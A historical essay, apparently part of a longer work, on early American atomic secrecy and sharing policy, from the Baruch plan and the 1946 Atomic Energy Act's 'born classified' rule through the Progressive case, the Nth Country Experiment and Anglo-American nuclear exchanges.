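Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. He also made explicit that the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied that control was working. Acheson and Lilienthal disliked the changes. Their plan relied on warning other countries of a violation in time for them to act, alone or together. A vote to punish a great power would add little, because enforcing it would mean war whether or not the rules allowed a veto.

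Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed reversing the order. Every country would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months. Negotiations on enforcement would follow. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it would have given them up in return for the kind of unenforced promise that Forrestal had warned about.

The Soviet government had reasonable grounds for refusing Baruch's version. The United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations, and without a veto that majority could have voted to punish the Soviet Union. An authority run by mostly non-communist countries would have controlled an important Soviet industry. If the talks failed halfway, only the Americans would have had bombs and experience in making them. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan,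 while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan had no chance without Soviet agreement.

Baruch made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, but the original plan probably would not have succeeded either. According to a record published by the State Department, Oppenheimer himself told John Hancock, one of Baruch's colleagues, that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the existing Russian one. Byrnes had made the same objection the previous October. Putting dangerous plants under an international authority would have reduced the number of things to inspect, but inspectors would still have needed to be able to search for secret plants.

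### Would an earlier offer have changed Stalin's decision?

David Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he strongly agreed with Bohr when he started writing his history of the Soviet bomb, but not when he finished. He found it very hard to imagine Stalin seeing the bomb as a common threat and a basis for cooperation. Stalin expected a war in perhaps twenty or thirty years and was investing heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines to prepare for it. He would have wanted a bomb for that war however well the Americans had behaved in 1945.

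The timing also weakens the case for Stimson's proposal. Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson sent his memorandum to Truman, so an agreement would have had to persuade him to stop a project he had just decided to expand enormously. American scientific information was a weak inducement because spies had already given him much of it. Bohr had counted on the value of that information, but neither he nor Stimson knew how much of it Stalin already had.

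Stimson was right that pressuring the Soviet Union with the bomb would not work. Holloway says that Soviet policy after Hiroshima was to build a bomb quickly and, in the meantime, to refuse to be intimidated, so that the Americans would gain no diplomatic benefit from theirs. So Byrnes gained little by keeping the bomb in the background of his negotiations. But the failure of pressure does not show that trust would have worked, and Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb either way.

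Holloway still thinks Truman should have been franker at Potsdam. Truman could have said that the United States was working on an atomic bomb, that it knew the Soviet Union was too, and that the two countries would have to discuss after the war how to handle this terrible new thing. Holloway believes this might have removed some of the bitterness that the bomb left between them. He concedes that Stalin might have taken this as a threat, and might have asked for information that Truman would not give.

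It seems Truman should have told Stalin frankly about the bomb, mainly because he had little to lose. Stalin already knew about the project, so telling him could not have shortened the American monopoly by much, if at all. Truman's vague remark did not reassure Stalin, and three Soviet officials at the conference later remembered him responding that they would have to speed up their own work. The possible benefit of a frank statement was also small, but it did not depend on Soviet inspection, American disclosure or Stalin giving up his bomb. Holloway found that the two governments also did not discuss the substance of atomic control at all between Hiroshima and June 1946.

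News of Soviet spying probably hardened opinion in Congress, but it is less likely to have prevented an agreement on international control. In February 1946, while Lilienthal's board was writing its plan, newspapers reported that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring, which turned out to include Alan Nunn May. That summer Congress restricted the exchange of atomic information even with allies. However, King had told Truman about the spies at the end of September 1945, and six weeks later the two men joined Attlee in offering to negotiate. Byrnes and Forrestal had made their main objections by the end of October, months before the public knew about the spies. Stalin's crash programme was already six months old when the story broke.

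## How did the Atomic Energy Act decide what could be released?

While American officials debated what to offer Stalin, Congress had to decide what atomic information Americans could share with anyone. The Manhattan Project's secrecy had depended on army orders, and a civilian agency was about to take over the project. Many scientists feared that the War Department meant to keep its wartime controls. Fermi warned that the United States would lose its scientific lead unless scientists could do research freely.

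### From McMahon's draft to Restricted Data

Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, introduced on 20 December 1945, gave the scientists most of what they wanted. It promised "free dissemination of basic scientific information" and let a new Atomic Energy Commission restrict only "related technical information". The bill counted all "results capable of accomplishment" as basic science and the techniques for accomplishing them as technical. Richard Hewlett, the official historian of the American atomic programme, described what happened to the bill in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

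Under this definition, anyone could have published the fact that a graphite reactor works, and the Commission could have withheld the method for making the graphite. But a result, such as the carbon measurement that Szilard fought to keep out of the journals in 1940, can be very useful to a rival.

McMahon's committee gave up the distinction after almost four months of hearings and private sessions. Its members cared less about scientific freedom than the scientists did, and news of Soviet spying in Canada broke while they were working. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, also told them that the Espionage Act did not clearly cover people who passed on secrets by word of mouth without provable subversive intent, or information that private individuals had discovered for themselves.

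In April 1946 the committee changed the title of the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". It deleted the promise of free dissemination and replaced the two kinds of information with one, called Restricted Data. Restricted Data meant "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material, or its use to produce power. The only exception was data the Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

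In their report on the bill, the senators conceded that the American secrets were "secrets of nature" that other nations could and would discover, and that keeping them gave less protection every day. The House was more hostile to openness. Conservatives there called the bill a plot to give the bomb to the Soviet Union, and proposed requiring a unanimous vote of the five commissioners to release anything. The bill survived one crucial vote by nine votes, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

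### Born classified

Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that any information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, and that the government's only power is to release it. Under the ordinary American system, information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. People later called Restricted Data "born classified", though the Commission itself almost never used the phrase.

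The definition did not mention where the data came from, so it seemed to cover an idea that a private citizen had at home. He could legally have the idea, but without a security clearance he might not be allowed to keep his own notes on it. Passing it on was a crime if he had reason to believe that doing so would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison, or death if he intended to injure the country and a jury recommended it. The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) also required people who invented something useful for making fissile material or atomic weapons to report it to the Commission, usually within sixty days, unless they applied for a patent in that time. They could not patent anything that had no other use.

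In July 1947, less than a year after the Act passed, Attorney General Tom Clark told the Atomic Energy Commission that Congress seemed to have meant the law to cover private work, but that applying it to such work was "not lacking in difficulties". He suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to the Act. The Commission sent his letter to Congress, which did nothing. The question hardly mattered at first, because the Commission owned almost everything that produced fissile material and its contractors worked under its security rules.

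Section 10 of the Act also banned any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against military use were in place. Truman, Attlee and King had announced a similar condition in November 1945, but the Act let Congress decide when it had been met. The talks on international control soon failed, so there were no safeguards for Congress to recognize.

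The ban applied to Britain, which had helped build the bomb, as much as to the Soviet Union. The Commission could declassify a finding and publish it for anyone to read, including the Soviets. But it could not share a finding about industrial uses with even one ally while that finding was still secret.

### What the Tolman Committee recommended

The Act left the Commission to decide what it could safely publish, and the Commission took over a policy that scientists had already written for the army. In November 1945 Groves had asked Richard Tolman, who had helped write the rules for the Smyth Report, to write rules for the rest of the project's papers. Tolman formed a committee with six other scientists, including Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Compton. It produced its first report within days of its first meeting.

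Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, lists the committee's criteria. There were eight reasons for releasing something:

- It would advance general science, or general technology.
- It would advance nuclear science or nuclear technology, with military and non-military advances counted separately (four reasons in all).
- People outside the project already largely knew it.
- They could easily get it from theory or minor experiments.

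The three reasons against release were that it would endanger military security, that it would weaken the American position in international discussions, and that it would endanger the government's patents. The second reason was based on treating secrets as something to bargain with, as Bohr had. The committee considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release but decided against it because almost any fact of nature would eventually have qualified.

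The committee's members did not believe that hiding science could make the country safer in the long term. They accepted that if war was likely within five or ten years, there were probably good reasons to control much scientific information closely. But they thought such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. How much to release therefore depended on a forecast of war, which a chemist reviewing documents in Tennessee was in no position to make. The committee expected the weight of each criterion to change with the state of knowledge and the international situation.

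Nobody can say whether the warning about twenty years was right, because the government did not keep basic science secret for that long. The scientists who made the forecast also wanted to publish, so it is hard to separate from their interests. Still, they had just spent years working under secrecy and knew how it had hindered them.

Army officers at first blocked publication of anything the committee's guide did not specifically list as unclassified, which was not how the committee had meant it to be used. Scientists complained that the guide was supposed to give broad guidance and leave the details to expert reviewers, and they soon got their way. In August 1946 the four most senior reviewers went further than Tolman's committee, telling Groves that trying to keep facts of nature secret even for a year or two was bad for the country.

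### Three standards, 1946 to 1954

Congress had meanwhile set a stricter standard than Tolman's. The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Nearly any technical fact might help an adversary a little, and the Commission's second director of classification said it was hard to conclude that releasing one would do no harm. On a literal reading, the Act did not let the Commission weigh that harm against the benefits of release to Americans.

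The Commission read the law less literally. In 1949 it said that decisions about secrecy should weigh an item's value to hostile interests against the value to the United States of spreading it. It argued that the country's real assets were the experience of its industry, the knowledge of its scientists and the momentum of its research, all of which depended on free access to information. On this reasoning, publishing a finding might have no adverse effect overall if withholding it would also weaken the national defence.

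By 1950 the Commission had three principles: weapon information should stay secret, basic science should be free unless directly related to weapons, and the United States should not exchange information on industrial uses with other nations until international control existed. For everything else, the Commission asked whether release would help the American atomic programme more than a potential enemy's. The second principle brought back much of the distinction that McMahon's committee had abandoned as unworkable. The Commission's reviewers could recognize basic science case by case, even though Congress could not define it in a statute.

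In 1954 President Eisenhower asked Congress to revise the law, partly because companies wanted to build power reactors. He said restrictions based on an American monopoly were "inconsistent with the nuclear realities of 1954". The new Act kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, and such data was still classified from the moment it was created. But the Commission could now release any data it decided could be published "without undue risk", and Congress told it to review its secrets continuously. The Act also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for sharing information.

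| Year | Standard for release | What counted in favour | What counted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Tolman Committee's criteria | Progress in science and technology; ease of discovery | Harm to security, diplomacy or patents |
| 1946 | No adverse effect on defence and security | Nothing, on a literal reading | Any harm |
| 1950 | More help to the American programme than to a potential enemy's | Help to the American programme | Help to the enemy's programme |
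| 1954 | No undue risk to defence and security | Scientific and industrial progress; public understanding | Risk that officials judged too great |

### Applying the 1950 question

The 1950 question could favour release. One example is the reactor poisoning at Hanford, which Groves had cut from the second edition of the Smyth Report. The Commission's own laboratories already knew about the problem and could receive secret reports through its distribution lists. Among Americans, publication would therefore have helped only those outside the programme, such as university physicists and companies interested in power reactors. But it would have helped the Soviet Union even less. Kurchatov's production reactor had started in 1948 and made the plutonium for a bomb, so its operators had almost certainly encountered the problem.

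An American official in 1950 did not know the history of Kurchatov's reactor, but could infer some of it from the debris of the Soviet test. The finding being considered for release would have been much more useful to the Soviet Union in 1946, before any Soviet reactor had run, and officials might well have kept it secret then. A country just starting to build reactors could still have gained a lot from it in 1950, but that gain did not count under the Act's test unless officials considered the country a potential enemy.

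In 1950, American researchers found that Teller's early idea for a hydrogen bomb would not work. The Commission's first principle kept this finding secret because it was weapon information, without weighing the benefit of publication to Americans against the help it would give the Soviet Union. Weighing the two also favors secrecy. The Americans who most needed the finding worked at Los Alamos and already had it. Publication might have saved Zeldovich's group in the Soviet Union several years of work on the same idea, although the group would still have had to find a better one.

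A reviewer could recognize the danger of this second finding only by guessing what Soviet scientists were trying. Otherwise it could easily have seemed harmless, because it described a bomb that nobody could build. In 1950 he had some basis for guessing, since Fuchs, who had just confessed to spying, knew of Teller's idea, but usually he would have had much less evidence.

### What the reviewers released, and what they hid

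The army had declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946. In 1947 some 120 scientists and engineers reviewed about 1,200 more for the Commission and recommended releasing over 1,000 of them. This suggests, though only weakly, that much of what the law kept secret did not need to be, because the reviewers saw mainly papers that people had asked to publish and presumably thought safe. The slow pace was a bigger problem. The wartime project had left hundreds of thousands of documents, and at 1,200 a year, reviewing even 100,000 would have taken more than eighty years.

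The Atomic Energy Commission reduced the need for formal review of individual papers by releasing whole subjects. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments, and all physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Scientists still could not do unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or the development of reactors. But laboratory directors could now publish reports in the unrestricted fields on their own authority, and by 1949 more than half of the technical papers from the Commission's laboratories came out without a formal declassification review.

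According to figures that the Energy Department gave in the 1990s, the government had released all its basic atomic science by 1953 and everything on civilian nuclear power by 1959. About half of its information on weapon technology was still secret in 1993. The first date is striking because the strict standard of 1946 was still in force. The Commission's willingness to weigh benefits seems to have mattered more than the wording of the law. (The figure is also a little circular, since the Commission excluded anything directly related to weapons from the science it considered free.)

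After 1954 the reviews got much larger. Between April 1955 and February 1956, 35 scientists and engineers reviewed 30,773 secret reports of possible commercial interest and declassified 10,916 of them. By January 1960 nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was public. Groves had insisted on removing much of this subject from the Smyth Report. Power companies needed the technology, but as Quist points out, it was also useful for separating plutonium for weapons.

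Reviewing documents quickly caused mistakes. In early 1973 about 25 people at Los Alamos reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly one per person per minute over an eight-hour day. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later reported that six per cent of the documents declassified at Los Alamos that year should have stayed secret. In 1978 a man without a clearance found one of the wrongly declassified documents, a report with significant information on weapon design, in the open section of the laboratory's library.

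Officials also kept secrets that had nothing to do with defence. Manhattan Project scientists had conducted radiation experiments on people during the war, and in 1947 and 1948 Commission officials told the classification staff not to declassify documents about the experiments. The officials' reasons, which a federal advisory committee published in 1995, included "public relations", "legal suits" and "administrative embarrassment".

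No release standard allowed officials to withhold documents for such reasons. But information stayed secret until someone acted to release it, so officials could hide the experiments by making sure nobody did, without having to persuade anyone that the documents were dangerous. When the Commission reorganized its classification staff in 1949, one concern was a conflict of interest in the opposite direction, because the staff had worked under the person responsible for promoting publication.

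### Enforcement by request

In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of Hans Bethe's article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies already printed. The Commission never had to prove in court that the sentences were dangerous or that it had the power to censor them.

The question of ownership arose more directly in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that might enrich uranium in small, cheap plants that were easy to hide. The companies could learn much of what they needed from private research in Western Europe, without the Commission's help. In 1961 the Commission responded with a regulation that applied its secrecy rules even to companies that did not want access to government secrets. Later in the decade it asked four companies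 to stop their centrifuge research, and they did.

These cases show that the Commission could usually get what it wanted by asking. The editors and companies had reasons to stay on good terms with it, and few would have wanted to test a law that carried long prison terms. But in 1979 the government faced a magazine that wanted to challenge it.

### The *Progressive* case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no security clearance, had pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources, interviews and visits to weapon plants. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article to show that official secrecy was futile and hindered public debate. In February its managing editor sent a copy to the Energy Department, by then responsible for Restricted Data, and asked it to check the technical details.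 The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

The government argued that Morland's own work was born classified, and that even public facts could become secret again if someone combined them in a sufficiently dangerous way. It did not claim that he had stolen anything. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) agreed that the article contained important concepts that were not public. Bethe had said much the same in a statement submitted for the government. The defence's expert had used Bethe's censored 1950 article as one of his sources.

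Judge Robert Warren thought that Morland's article might help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb took a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. He noted that only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American explosion. He also saw no reason citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

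Warren's reasoning about blind alleys was good, since Zeldovich's group had wasted years in them. But he never estimated how much time the article would save or named a country it would help. There were few such countries, because each would also have needed the industry he described and would normally have had to build an atomic bomb first.

Warren settled the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". In this comparison he weighed how bad each mistake would be, but not how likely it was. A judge who reasoned only this way could ban almost any publication with a remote connection to nuclear war. Warren had also found that the article could materially shorten some countries' work, but he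 did not say how probable he thought it was that a war would follow.

Prompted by a brief from the Federation of American Scientists, he first offered the parties a panel of mediators. The mediation did not happen, and in late March he issued the injunction, which kept the article out of print for about six months. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter with much of the same content by Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case, an appeals court dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

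The lawsuit probably helped anyone who wanted to know whether Morland was right, because Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, stated in a public affidavit that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of the weapon. Until then, a foreign reader would have had to decide whether to believe a freelance writer. Groves had drawn attention to a sentence by deleting it, and the government now drew attention to a whole article with the lawsuit. The House Committee on Government Operations wanted to know why officials had given up their usual practice of making no comment.

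The Energy Department told the committee that the law had worked, since courts had enforced it, and blamed "unfortunate factual developments" for the publication. Representative Paul McCloskey, unconvinced, asked one of the department's lawyers whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. The lawyer said that might very well be true. Other editors would have noticed that the magazine had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs. No higher court decided whether the government can classify a private citizen's ideas, although Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent.

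### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the government had run an experiment relevant to how much protection its secrecy still gave. Intelligence analysts had worried about which country would be the fourth to get the bomb, and after France did so in 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country". In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from public information alone (Nuclear Museum, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

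The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use ordinary technical support, including computers, but no secret information. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing so that nobody could give them hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents. The work was supposed to take a year but lasted from May 1964 to April 1967, and used about three person-years.

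All three physicists needed high-level security clearances, because any design they produced would be secret as soon as they thought of it. The government eventually released the summary report, but removed even the list of published works the physicists had read.

The laboratory called the experiment a success. Fulton told colleagues in a State Department memorandum, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, that the three men had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the senior weapons designer who edited the summary report, had told him the weapon would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

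Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the evidence supports this. Nobody built the bomb, and most of the official evaluation is still secret. In the public parts, two Livermore reviewers wrote that their own calculations disagreed with the team's and that confidence in the team's prediction seemed unwarranted. Documents released since then show that officials called the experiment a success, but they do not include the calculations, so an outsider cannot tell how well the bomb would have worked.

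Even a complete success would not have shown that anyone could design a bomb. Frank said that the three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and that understanding is much harder to transfer than a set of blueprints. They also produced only a paper design and did not have to build a weapon. The report estimated that a plutonium production complex would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. A small country would probably have needed at least three years to build one. If so, its designers could have worked from published sources during that time without delaying the bomb.

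The result casts more doubt on the release standards than on secrecy in general. Unlike the scientists of wartime Los Alamos, the team could read two decades of later literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Reviewers and editors had no reason to think that any one of those publications would give a country a bomb, and the standards gave officials no good way to judge what the publications would reveal together.

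### Should private ideas be born classified?

In 1980 the Department of Energy, which was responsible for weapon secrets, told Congress that the born-classified rule was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the war. Duane Sewell, its Assistant Secretary for Defense Programs, had tried to persuade *The Progressive* not to publish. Government lawyers had argued in court that the rule gave officials time to judge a discovery before anyone revealed it. The centrifuge shows why officials did not want to exempt private work. A cheap way of enriching uranium would be just as useful to a foreign weapon programme if a company had invented it.

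Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, told the same committee that the government could not make public information secret again. He found it intolerable that the government could declare his own idea to have been secret all along. McCloskey had a more practical objection. The department admitted it could not review everything private citizens wrote, so it would usually learn about a dangerous article only when the author sent it in or someone published it.

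The critics are more persuasive about private ideas, while the department is more persuasive about its own laboratories. Secrecy by default can work where the government knows who is doing the research and employs people to review it, although there must be some protection against officials who want to hide their mistakes. Outside the laboratories, the government depends on people to ask permission. The most cautious authors will ask, but when the government objects to publication by someone less cautious, it publicly confirms that the information is real.

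Official reviewers in the 1990s moved towards the critics' view. In 1995 a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended strict security around a few narrow areas and said that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wanted to keep something secret. In 1997 a panel of the Energy Department's own experts concluded that classification could delay a country's first nuclear weapon but could not prevent it, and proposed abolishing the born-classified rule. Congress left the rule in place, but a 1998 department regulation allowed only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy, acting personally and in writing, to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

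## What happened when information went to allies and to civilian programmes abroad?

The 1946 ban on exchanging industrial information applied to allies and enemies alike, although American officials trusted some countries more than others. Their trust in a particular country also changed with elections, spy scandals and the supply of uranium. Britain was one of the countries they trusted most, yet in fifteen years it gained a partnership, lost it, recovered a small part of it, lost most of that, and finally got nearly everything back.

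### Britain's wartime partnership

Roosevelt proposed a joint project after the MAUD report of 1941, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* attributes this partly to an imperial outlook that hid Britain's economic weakness. Within a year Britain could not find the steel or the skilled men for even a pilot enrichment plant, while the Manhattan Project was growing fast. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that the pioneering British research was "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join the project.

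The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 settled the matter. Britain and the United States pooled their work and promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without each other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, in the same short note that rejected Bohr's ideas. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this promise, and it was not kept.

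When Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear information in 1946, it did not know about the Quebec Agreement. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found out in May 1947, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*. One senator was astonished to learn that the British knew how to make a bomb. Two others, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, were outraged that the agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, had told his colleagues that Britain needed its own bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and the cabinet's inner circle had secretly decided in January 1947 to build one.

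### Information in exchange for uranium

The Americans soon needed Britain's help. Half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo was going to Britain, and without it the American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity. Hickenlooper and Vandenberg wanted to demand the ore in return for economic aid. The administration offered information instead, although the Act appeared to forbid sharing it. The Commission's lawyers, however, argued that an exchange was legal if the military judged that it would help the "common defense and security".

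In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada made an agreement they called a modus vivendi. The British and Canadians disliked the name, because diplomats mostly used it for adversaries who had to get along. Under the agreement the United States got all the Congo ore for two years, could draw on British stocks if that was not enough, and no longer needed British consent to use the bomb. In return, the three countries would exchange information in nine areas, which did not include weapons but did include health and safety, extraction chemistry and the design of natural-uranium power reactors.

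James Forrestal, by now Secretary of Defense, had hoped that giving the British information would keep them from building their own atomic plants. Hewlett and Duncan note that nobody challenged him with the obvious alternative, that the British wanted the information to build such plants. In the spring of 1948 Walter Zinn, who ran the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, visited Britain and saw that its planned reactors were better suited to making plutonium than electricity, which British officials readily admitted.

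Lewis Strauss was alarmed, although the British had told Washington about their weapon programme in March. He told Forrestal that he did not object to Britain having atomic bombs, only to its making them, because information might leak or an invader might capture the plants. When an American official raised the danger of leaks that September, the head of the British scientific mission replied that his government had repeatedly invited the Americans to inspect its security, but they had never come.

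The exchange nearly collapsed that August over a planned visit to Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. Cyril Smith, a metallurgist who had helped develop ways of preparing plutonium for weapons, offered to stop there during a family holiday in England. The Commission's research director authorized him to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium". Plutonium was also a possible reactor fuel, and neither man meant the discussion to cover weapons. Strauss saw the authorization on 12 August and insisted that the acting chairman stop Smith, who got the message the next day, before he had visited Harwell or revealed anything. But Hickenlooper and Vandenberg had also heard about the authorization, and they never regained confidence in the exchange.

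By December 1949 the negotiators were discussing a much larger deal, in which Britain would limit itself to two production reactors and a small enrichment plant, and would trade its plutonium for finished American bombs. Scientists from all three countries would work together without any closed areas. The deal was far from settled, because the commissioners disliked the British terms and Congress might have refused them. On 2 February 1950 the Commission learned that Klaus Fuchs was a Soviet spy, and the talks stopped.

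Fuchs had headed theoretical physics at Harwell. In November 1947 he came to Washington with the British delegation to a conference on which secrets the three countries should keep. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy and helped draft the principles of the modus vivendi, defected in 1951. Strauss had been right about leaks, but Fuchs got his most damaging information at Los Alamos, under American security, and cutting Britain off afterwards could not get it back.

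### Did the cut-off delay the British bomb?

Britain exploded its first atomic device on 3 October 1952, 69 months after deciding to build one. The Soviet Union had taken 48 months from the start of its crash programme. It had spies but, unlike Britain, no team of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Shortages and a weak economy also slowed the British, so American secrecy cannot explain the whole difference.

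Most of the commissioners believed in 1948 that the British had learned enough during the war to make a bomb by themselves. The British still lacked the Americans' experience of production. A group of officials and scientists who met at Princeton in January 1949 thought American help could speed the British up, but did not estimate by how much. Zinn wondered why Britain was developing a new gas-cooled reactor when it could have used the proven design from Hanford. The British had technical reasons for their choice, so secrecy was not the only reason for that work. Christopher Hinton, a British nuclear engineer, even believed the cut-off would make the British think for themselves.

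The cut-off probably delayed Britain somewhat, but it also made an independent British bomb more likely. Brown concludes that Britain built one partly because it distrusted the United States. Under the plan of December 1949, Britain would have postponed its own weapons and received American ones. The Americans who wanted no atomic plants in Britain might therefore have done better by sharing more. Britain built the plants anyway, and the United States lost some useful British research.

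The Princeton group also thought that helping Britain would not affect when the Soviet Union got a bomb. They did not know that Fuchs, who worked at Harwell, was a Soviet spy. If Washington had shared its newest weapon designs with Harwell in 1948, some might well have reached Moscow.

Eisenhower thought the restrictions on allies were unreasonable, but Britain gained little from his sympathy until the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites in autumn 1957. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" and proposed pooling their efforts. In 1958 Congress amended the law and the two governments signed a Mutual Defense Agreement. The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. Britain qualified because it had already tested a hydrogen bomb.

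This condition meant that weapon information went to Britain, the ally that needed it least because it already had the bomb. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid creating new nuclear powers, but it also gave other allies a reason to build a bomb before asking for help.

### The Norwegian isotope

Strauss had also been fighting over a much smaller transfer, the sale of radioisotopes to foreign scientists. These are radioactive forms of ordinary elements that can be made in reactors. Doctors use them in treatment, and researchers use them to follow a substance through a body or a piece of metal. By the middle of 1947, the American government had 96 unfilled requests from foreign scientists, 73 of them for medical work. *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953* (Creager, 2009) traces the argument over whether to sell.

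None of the isotopes on the proposed list could directly help anyone make a bomb. But working with them would give foreign scientists experience useful in atomic energy, and the United States could not control where a buyer sent the isotopes next. Strauss argued that if the Commission would not ship isotopes to Russia, it should not export them at all.

The other four commissioners voted for isotope exports in August 1947. They expected goodwill, useful publications and perhaps better access to foreign uranium. A Canadian reactor had also just started up, so buyers would soon have another source. Recipients had to report their results and open their laboratories to qualified visitors from any country. According to one memorandum, the exports would help intelligence, because a well-known scientist who did not apply for isotopes might be doing more dangerous work.

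Strauss asked for a monthly list of the shipments. In the spring of 1949 he found that the Commission had sent one millicurie of radioactive iron to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which wanted to study how iron moves through steel at high temperatures. Hickenlooper, who was then accusing David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, of "incredible mismanagement", argued in congressional hearings that the research might lead to better jet engines and that the shipment broke the ban on exchanging industrial information. Norway was a founding member of NATO, so better Norwegian jet engines would presumably have helped the United States.

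The ban applied only if an isotope counted as information or as atomic energy. AIP's *Radioactive Isotopes*, a 1951 news article, reports that Hickenlooper argued isotopes were a form of atomic energy because matter and energy are equivalent. Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the Commission's scientific advisers, answered that coal, oil and people were also atomic energy by the Act's definition. He also told the committee that isotopes were about as useful for military atomic energy as a shovel.

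Strauss was right that the Commission lost control of an isotope once it left the country, but he never showed that this mattered. Neither the iron nor a gram of uranium ore would have brought a Soviet bomb any closer if it had been passed on to Moscow. The iron was also poorly suited to smuggling because it loses half its radioactivity every six or seven weeks. Strauss had a better case about the steel research, which could have had military uses, but the same is true of most metallurgy.

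In October 1949 the committee's majority found that the exports were legal and cleared the Commission of mismanagement. The hearings still exhausted Lilienthal and made the Commission more cautious. In 1951 it nevertheless raised the number of isotopes available for export from 26 to 99 and allowed industrial uses. By then, no Soviet-bloc country had shown interest in buying on the Commission's terms.

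### Atoms for Peace and India

In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The 1954 Act made this programme, known as Atoms for Peace, possible. The United States would sign an agreement with each recipient instead of refusing help until the world had agreed on international control. The recipient promised to use what it got peacefully and usually accepted safeguards, which meant keeping accounts of its nuclear material and letting inspectors check them. From 1957 the new International Atomic Energy Agency gradually took over more of the inspecting. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, helped to run the programme.

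In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal board refused to rely on inspectors and proposed international ownership instead. By 1954 that plan had failed, and Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union could all offer reactors or isotopes themselves. If the United States had refused to help other countries, it would have lost influence without keeping the technology from anyone for long.

The Commission began to declassify most civilian reactor technology in April 1955. That August, scientists from dozens of countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference, where the nuclear powers competed to show how much they could publish. They described in detail both reactors and reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Power companies were interested in reprocessing because they hoped to use the plutonium as fuel. But it was also the main remaining step to fissile material for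 a country that wanted a bomb and already had a reactor.

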